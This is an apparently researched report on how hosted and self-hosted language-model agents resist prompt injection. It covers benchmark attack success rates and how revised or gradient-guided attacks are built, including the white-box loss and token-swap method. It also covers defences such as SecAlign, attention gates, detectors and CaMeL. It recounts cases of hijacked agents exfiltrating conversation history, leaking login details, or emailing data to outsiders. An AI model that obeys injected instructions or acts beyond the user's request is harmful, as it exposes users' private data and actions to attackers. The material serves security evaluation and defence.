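| Model | InjecAgent, standard | InjecAgent, revised | AgentDojo, standard | AgentDojo, revised |
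|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0% | 33.1% | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.0% | 44.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.6% | 64.5% | 26.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.2% | 90.3% | 32.9% | 47.8% |

All four models appeared safe on the standard InjecAgent tests, with little difference between them. The revised attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against DeepSeek as against GLM. Revising the attacks raised success rates less on AgentDojo, partly because its standard attacks already worked fairly well.

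Revision alone did not produce such large increases. On the InjecAgent cases that ask Qwen to take a directly harmful action, revising the plain attack raised its success rate from zero to 18.3%. An attack with a good disguise succeeded 24.2% of the time without revision and 66.7% with it. The disguises came from strategies people had used in Gray Swan's competition.

Chen and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3.5-27B to see why a small change in wording could matter so much. Revising the injected text increased the attention it received in the model's middle and later layers. The model was usually confident both when it followed an injection and when it ignored one, and uncertain mainly when it followed one partway, which suggests a threshold between ignoring and following. When the researchers raised the attention to the injected text in 32 failed attacks, the agent's behaviour changed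 in 15 of them. If other models work the same way, a score of zero doesn't show whether the attacks were far from working or had almost worked.

None of the four models was hosted, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models are worse than hosted ones against an attacker who adapts. Hosted models can also fail badly, as Opus 5 did against Anthropic's stronger coding attacker. In Chen and colleagues' extra experiment on Claude Code, revised attacks achieved five of nine goals, compared with one for the plain attacks. That experiment tested Anthropic's agent software with another company's open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.1, and the software approved actions automatically, so it doesn't measure how well Anthropic's own models resist these attacks.

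Wang and colleagues compared hosted and self-hosted models under adaptive attack, with up to 12 rounds of revision. On simulated everyday apps, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3 were the more resistant models, though attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time against each. Attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded half the time. The full set for these apps has only 51 attacks, too few to rank the three better models reliably, but the results don't suggest that Kimi belongs in a lower class than the other two.

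### Why the results differ

The attacker's skill explains much of why the gap varies between tests. Models differ most under attacks of moderate strength, because very weak attacks fail against nearly every model and very strong ones succeed against nearly every model. Gray Swan's human competitors were skilled enough to expose differences that AgentDojo's standard attacks miss. When a model writes the attacks, the results also depend on which model it is. In Wang and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded only 29% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna as the attacker, because it often refused to write them, and at least 50% of the time with DeepSeek, Kimi or Claude.

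The agent software can change how models rank even when the attacks stay the same. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested five hosted models on OpenClaw and two related platforms. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time without extra protection and 22% of the time on SeClaw, a hardened version of OpenClaw. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was close to 22% on every platform, so the two models would look equally safe in the SeClaw results alone.

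Part of SeClaw's improvement came from removing features that attackers could use, such as a way of loading plug-ins. The tests also cover malicious add-ons and tampered settings, so the rates don't measure injection alone. On the injection tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw, so hardened software doesn't help every model.

Other evidence on agent software is weaker. Wei and colleagues found that attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, a lighter agent. Each agent was tested on at most 120 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple agent and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex, where 22.4% worked. Some of the rest would have failed in the original agent too, because successful attacks often fail when repeated.

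Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Gray Swan usually required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user, while Wang and colleagues often counted an attempt to call the harmful tool even if the call failed. In INFUSE, the average success rates for open-weight and hosted models were almost equal when a judge model scored the runs, but automatic checks for actual damage gave 13.1% for open-weight models and 16.8% for hosted ones. Neither method is very accurate. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the human labellers thought the agent had complied.

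An attack success rate can also be low because the agent does very little. In Wang and colleagues' tests on everyday apps, Meta-SecAlign followed only 2.1% of the attacks, but it scored 22.9% on ordinary tasks, compared with 82.5% for an undefended DeepSeek agent.

Finally, the tests cover different generations of models. GPT-5.1, which did worst in ClawSafety, came out before OpenAI began training its models against predecessors of GPT-Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have had several successors, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the best in NTBench. None of these comparisons includes Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

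### What holds in every comparison

A hosted model usually had the lowest attack success rate, but another hosted model often had the highest. In LivePI, ClawSafety and INFUSE, the open-weight models all fell between those two extremes. A buyer who knows only that a model is hosted can therefore infer little about how well it resists injection.

Knowing the developer helps more. Leaving aside Sonnet's shortened runs in INFUSE, an Anthropic model came first, joint first or second in LivePI, ClawSafety, INFUSE and each set of near-target errors in NTBench. No other developer did well so consistently. OpenAI's and Google's models ranged from among the best to the worst, depending on the model and the test. Among large open-weight models, Kimi usually did better than DeepSeek, and it beat at least one hosted model in LivePI, ClawSafety and most of NTBench.

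These results are compatible with Gray Swan's. The best hosted models still lead the open-weight ones in most tests hard enough to separate them. The lead is much less certain for an average hosted model, and it can disappear when the attacker asks for a small error instead of an obvious theft.

A high success rate on a fixed list of attacks is informative, though a low one proves little. A model that often fails against crude, unrevised injections is a poor choice for an agent that reads text from strangers, whether the model is hosted or self-hosted.

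## What self-hosting costs and allows a defender

An attacker can download the same model as the defender and practise on a private copy for as long as they like. No provider sees the attempts or closes the account. What the attacker learns stays useful until the defender replaces the model.

These disadvantages come from publishing the weights, so they are the same whoever runs the server. Attackers can download Kimi whether a business rents it from a hosting company or runs it on its own machines.

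Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder for attackers to practise on it but doesn't prevent them from doing so. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one worked, which required only the target's replies. Standard attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark never worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted model, but after practising on Luna, the small model succeeded 36% of the time. A criminal who tried this would have to pay for every attempt and might lose the account.

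### Gradient-guided search

Published weights also make white-box attacks possible, in which software uses the model's own parameters to compute an injection. The attacker first chooses the words the model should write, such as the start of a call to the email tool. Call those tokens y₁ to yₘ, and call the model's whole input x. The attacker can change only a few tokens of x, usually a short string next to the injected instruction. The search looks for the string that makes this loss as small as possible:

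L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)].

The loss is small when the model is likely to write the attacker's words. It is about 3.0 if the probability of the whole sequence is 5%, and about 0.2 if the probability is 80%.

Nobody could try every string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Gradients narrow the choice. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient ∇L gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each number. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, swapping them should change the loss by roughly

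(e′ − e) · ∇L.

A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible swap. The estimates are rough because gradients are accurate only for tiny changes, and a swap is a larger one. The software therefore runs the model on a few hundred promising candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting text is usually gibberish to a human reader.

The gradients may help less than this suggests. *May I have your Attention?* compared the usual search with one that picked its candidates at random, in the setting SecAlign's developers had used for their own tests. Over 50 examples, the random version did about as well. But it still needs the exact probability the model assigns to the attacker's words, which someone who sees only a hosted model's replies does not have.

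The paper's own attack begins with a different loss, which falls as the model's attention to the injected instruction increases. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. After a few hundred rounds, the search switches to the usual loss.

### White-box results on StruQ and SecAlign

The table shows how often each search succeeded in making a model with SecAlign training begin its answer with the attacker's target word. SecAlign trains a model to follow the user's instruction over an injected one.

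| Model with SecAlign | Tokens the attacker could choose | Usual search | Attention loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| | 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| | 35 | 45% | 72.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
| | 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| | 35 | 70% | 82.5% |

Each figure comes from only 40 examples, but a few extra tokens clearly made a large difference on Llama. An email has room for far more than 35 tokens. Models with StruQ training did worse. The researchers broke 38 of 40 examples on Mistral and 31 of 40 on Llama by running the two searches one after the other with 20 tokens.

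SecAlign's developers had reported much lower attack success rates for the usual search. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested the models that SecAlign's and StruQ's developers had released and also found much higher rates. It notes that the original tests relied mainly on a single injected instruction. Adapting the search to the defences raised its success rate by about another 20 percentage points.

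The attacks have since improved further. In *Claudini* (2026), automated white-box search succeeded in every test on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign and got up to 80% of harmful requests past gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much computing such attacks need. To break half of a set of AgentDojo cases, they needed about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had SecAlign training. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about a minute per case. SecAlign therefore added almost nothing to the computing this attacker needed, although it does stop cruder attacks.

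Some newer training methods have done better. Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, report that the usual gradient search succeeded 5.8% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B trained with it. However, SecAlign also did well against that search until other researchers tried better ones. *LocalAlign* (2026) trains a model on injections that stay close to the user's task. An adaptive gradient attack quickly brought its loss close to zero on Meta-SecAlign, but its final loss on the LocalAlign model was higher than its starting loss on Meta-SecAlign.

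White-box attacks are probably not the main danger to someone running a private agent. The attacks in the table assume that the attacker knows the model's entire input, including the system prompt and the user's request, but a stranger who sends an email rarely knows either. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable on language models and recommend attacks that work on ordinary text. Their trained attacker broke StruQ in every case they tried by writing readable messages that posed as system instructions. For most owners, the bigger risk of public weights is that attackers can practise writing such messages in private.

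### What the owner can do with the weights

A company that self-hosts a model can keep all of the model's input in-house, so no provider receives its email. This doesn't protect the email from prompt injection, because an injected instruction can still make an agent on a private server forward the inbox to a stranger if the agent has permission to send email.

The owner of a self-hosted model also decides when it changes. Injection test results from March still apply in June if the owner hasn't changed the model, whereas a provider can change a hosted model's default settings between two tests, as happened with some of Gray Swan's runs on Claude. However, a known weakness in a self-hosted model also remains until the owner fixes it.

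A defender who has a model's weights can change the model itself. Shilov and colleagues add attention gates to the model's heads, the separate units that carry out attention. Each head gets a learned gate for each source of text. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction, and training sets its gates at 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text. Multiplying by the gates gives attention weights of 0.5 and 0.05, so after they are rescaled to add up to 1, the request gets 91% of the head's attention. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text normally, so the model can still summarise it.

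On Llama 3.3 70B, the method trains 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. The best of the trained text-writing attackers succeeded 99% of the time against the original model, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with the gates. On gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 97%, 85% and 10%. The gates also reduced ordinary performance less than SecAlign did. On the MMLU-Pro exam, with five worked examples provided, Llama scored 56.3% unmodified, 54.8% with the gates and 16.1% with SecAlign.

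The gates may be less effective than those success rates suggest. An attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss model succeeded so rarely that it had few rewards to learn from, and a better-trained one might succeed more often. White-box search still broke half of the gated model's cases with about three times as much computing, or two and a half minutes on the chip above. The gates also depend on the surrounding software to label untrusted text correctly.

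An owner can also watch or alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Ye and colleagues, for example, used a probe to measure how much a piece of text registered as coming from the user. *CounterSteer* (2026) suppresses injections by changing this activity, a technique called activation steering. Against an attacker with six rounds of revision, it lowered the attack success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. On a Llama 3.1 model the rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%, so the owner of a different model would have to test the technique again.

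Customers of a closed model can't add gates or steering themselves. Its provider can, and may already do something similar.

### Detectors for a private server

An owner who can't use a provider's injection detector can download one. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier, with 86 million parameters in its first version, and PIGuard is similar. Meta's LlamaFirewall runs several classifiers around an agent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks whether a message breaks a policy supplied by the owner, which could cover injected instructions.

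PIGuard did best of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested under adaptive attack. The other three, including Prompt Guard, nearly always failed. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notices, which a detector can't block without also blocking genuine ones. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either, which is a reason to expect a package such as LlamaFirewall to add only limited protection. Paying for a secret detector may not help much, since Google's proprietary Model Armor also nearly always failed, although the attacker in these tests could see each detector's confidence score.

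*CounterSteer* used a weaker attacker, which makes the differences between defences easier to see.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 36.0% |
| SecAlign | 16.0% | – |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% |

Most of the attacks that beat Prompt Guard 2 on gpt-oss needed no revision, and the attacker's starting texts alone succeeded 49.9% of the time. PIGuard did much better, but attacks on Qwen succeeded more often in banking tasks (77.1%) than on average. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that PIGuard was weaker than standard tests suggest. It blocked every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time, even though the attacker saw only whether each injection had worked.

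Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are poor choices for this job. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, both chat classifiers did much worse than a few rules in the system prompt.

Detectors can also stop an agent from doing its work, because deleting a suspicious email deletes the useful part too. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 61% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with no defence and 32% with a detector. Repeating the user's request raised the figure to 70%.

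Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is useless because attackers will look for the other 1%. That is too harsh for crude injections sent to thousands of inboxes, which even a mediocre detector will often catch. But it is a fair warning against giving an agent dangerous permissions because a detector is running.

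### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Other designs assume that the model will sometimes follow an injection. In June 2025, Willison warned against agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination he called the lethal trifecta. An attacker needs all three to steal data. For example, an agent without private data has nothing to steal, and the attacker can't inject instructions into an agent that reads no outside text.

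An email assistant's inbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so the only part its owner can easily remove is the ability to send data out. That usually means blocking several routes, because besides sending mail, an agent may be able to open a link, fill in a web form or display an image from an outside address, which is how EchoLeak worked. The rule also covers only data theft, and an agent that can delete files can do harm without any connection to the outside world.

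A second idea of Willison's keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads emails or web pages. A quarantined model with no tools reads them instead. If the user wants a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it, and the surrounding software stores it under a label such as "email-summary-1". The privileged model can then use that label to have the software display the summary without reading it itself.

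This stops an email from adding an action, but not from corrupting one the user requested. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and if an attacker has edited the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document there without having followed any hostile instruction.

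### CaMeL

In 2025, Google DeepMind addressed this problem with a system called CaMeL. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

The privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the tools and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address. The privileged model plans every step without seeing any of the email, so the command is complete before the untrusted data arrives, as with a parameterised database query.

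An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter tags every value, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the email's untrusted status.

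Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. Here the policy might allow the reminder if the recipient is a known contact and otherwise ask the user. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't remove the check or add a step that forwards the inbox.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test software, so the agent might complete more tasks with a better set-up.

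Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, also found that CaMeL substantially lowered the completion rate on a set of industrial tasks shared among several agents. The drop averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so the researchers had to add the exact format of each tool's results to that tool's description. Stronger models generally planned better under these conditions. An owner who adopts CaMeL because a small local model is easy to fool may therefore find that the model also plans poorly.

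Peters-Gill and colleagues then looked for security gaps between agents. They used three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first read a database, the second coordinated the work and the third sent messages. An injection in the database did not affect the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the database's text in its request to the third agent, which treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider.

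On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks without CaMeL succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. With CaMeL on each agent, the average fell to 0.2%, and all the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. When agents had to pass untrusted values through a separate channel, no attacks succeeded.

CaMeL can't check whether a summary is true. If a hostile note makes the quarantined model report that a meeting is at 11 instead of 10, the error will get through even though the plan and policies worked correctly. CaMeL also handles vague requests poorly. When a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, CaMeL can't write the plan before reading the email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on such requests, which they consider typical of how people use agents.

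Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If the policies are too strict, the software will keep requesting approval, and users will start to approve everything. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce some wasted work by checking the whole plan before it runs. For example, if a company requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer, the check can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and return it to the privileged model for repair.

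### Using these designs with a hosted model

Avoiding the lethal trifecta, separating the two models and using CaMeL all depend on software around the model, so they work equally well with hosted models. Peters-Gill and colleagues used only hosted models in their experiments. A programmer who builds an agent on an API can also add an open detector, limit the tools' permissions and block unknown recipients. Users of a consumer app mostly have to rely on the defenses its provider built.

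The dual-model design lets a defender combine hosted and self-hosted models. Willison points out that a strong hosted model could write the plan while a small local one reads the private documents. The provider would then receive the user's request but not the documents.

A defender needs a local model only to isolate the system completely from the internet, since a hosted model needs a connection to its provider. A firewall that allows only that connection provides nearly the same isolation, but it can't control tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as web search. EchoLeak also showed that an approved service can pass data on to someone else.

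### One cloud service and one local app

Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published in June 2026, describes attacks on a hosted product and a local one. Brave makes a web browser with an AI assistant. Its researchers first asked Tabstack, a cloud service from Mozilla that lets agents use the web, to summarise a page. Invisible text on the page contained instructions to open a form on another site, enter the conversation history and submit it. The agent did so without asking for confirmation, and never wrote the summary. Tabstack had a setting for restricting the agent, but it was off by default.

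The other product, Cotypist, suggests the next words as someone types on a Mac. Its model runs entirely on that computer. The researchers put an instruction in a local document, and Cotypist began to suggest the word "banana" in a sentence about the weather in London. They also got it to suggest the user's login details. Cotypist can't act by itself, and its suggestions enter the text only when the user presses a key.

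Neither running the model in the cloud nor running it on a laptop prevented the injection. The attack on Tabstack was more serious because the agent could open pages and submit forms, and a local agent with the same abilities could have sent the data just as easily. Brave gives no success rates, so we can't tell from these two cases which model was easier to fool. Mozilla had a fix in place 19 days after Brave's report, and because the service runs in the cloud, its customers did not have to install anything.

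### Blocking the way out

Mikhalev (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evals*, ran six small open-weight models as agents in a cluster with no route to the internet and planted instructions in the business reports they read. The models followed the planted instructions in 17 of 72 attempts (24%). Nothing reached an outside address, and no model deleted a record.

The software that carried out the agent's requests blocked every email to an outside address. In one configuration, the model server also restricted what the models could write, so IBM's Granite could produce only internal addresses. When Mikhalev removed that restriction, Granite tried to send mail outside 37 times, and the software blocked each attempt.

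The models still sent colleagues 47 emails that nobody had asked for, in some cases because a model had replaced a forbidden outside address with an internal one. The block also stopped legitimate work. Qwen3.5-2B followed none of the planted instructions, but the software blocked it from sending a report that its users had asked it to send to a parent company's board.

### Two email agents and 100 hostile messages

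Suppose one company uses a robust hosted model with free access to the network, and another uses a weaker local model that can't send anything out. Each agent receives 100 hostile messages. If h is the chance that a message hijacks the agent, and a is the chance that a hijacked agent can carry out the harmful action, the expected number of successful attacks is

100 × h × a.

In this example, h is 0.5% for the hosted model, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition. For the local model, h is 20%, slightly below Mikhalev's 24% and the 22.0% that Nguyen and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates come from different tests, so they only illustrate the calculation. We also assume that the messages succeed or fail independently, and that a is 1 if nothing blocks the action and 0 if something does.

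The table adds two more agents. In each column, all 100 messages attempt the same kind of harm.

| Agent | Hijacks | Successful thefts | Successful deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, free network access | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local, can't send out | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hosted, outside addresses blocked | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Local, can't send out or delete | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The local agent is safer against theft even though attackers hijack it 40 times as often. The hosted agent has about a 39% chance of at least one theft in 100 attempts, if each has a 0.5% chance of success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Deletion needs no network, so the local agent loses data to deletion 40 times as often as the hosted one unless its owner also removes the permission to delete.

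In practice, blocks sometimes have holes. If q is the chance that the local agent's block has one that every hijacked agent can use, the expected number of thefts is 20q, which is lower than the hosted agent's 0.5 only if q is below 2.5%. But the chance of at least one theft is about q, so an owner who cares only about avoiding any theft should prefer the local agent if q is below 39%. The thresholds differ because a hole in the block would allow about 20 thefts, while the hosted agent's failures are rare and separate.

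The choice also depends on how bad each harm is. If half of the messages attempt theft and half attempt deletion, and both agents can delete mail, the local agent has the lower expected loss only if a theft does more than 39 times as much harm as a deletion. If 90% of the messages attempt theft, the threshold falls to about four times. A stolen inbox could easily be that much worse than a deleted email for a law firm with backups, but it might not be for a small shop without them.

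Nothing blocks either agent from giving a false summary. A message that changes a payment date or a meeting time does harm through the agent's answer, and the local model would probably give many more wrong answers than the hosted one. But the gap may be smaller than 40 to 1. In Gong and colleagues' language tasks, injections meant to cause a small error succeeded less than four times as often against Kimi K3 as against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

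The block is more valuable against a more skilled attacker. Anthropic's stronger coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 91% of attempts without the detector. At that rate, the hosted agent with free network access would suffer 91 thefts out of 100 attempts. A working block would still hold the local agent's thefts at zero, because its protection doesn't depend on the attacker's skill with words. The 91% rate may not apply to email, since it was measured on coding tasks with an attacker that had practised extensively.

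The two agents also do different jobs. The one that can't send anything out can sort mail and draft replies, but a person has to send them and could send out stolen data hidden in a draft. If the company instead gives the hosted model a list of approved recipients, it gets most of the protection from theft that blocking all sending provides, along with the model's low hijack rate. However, the provider receives the mail the agent reads.
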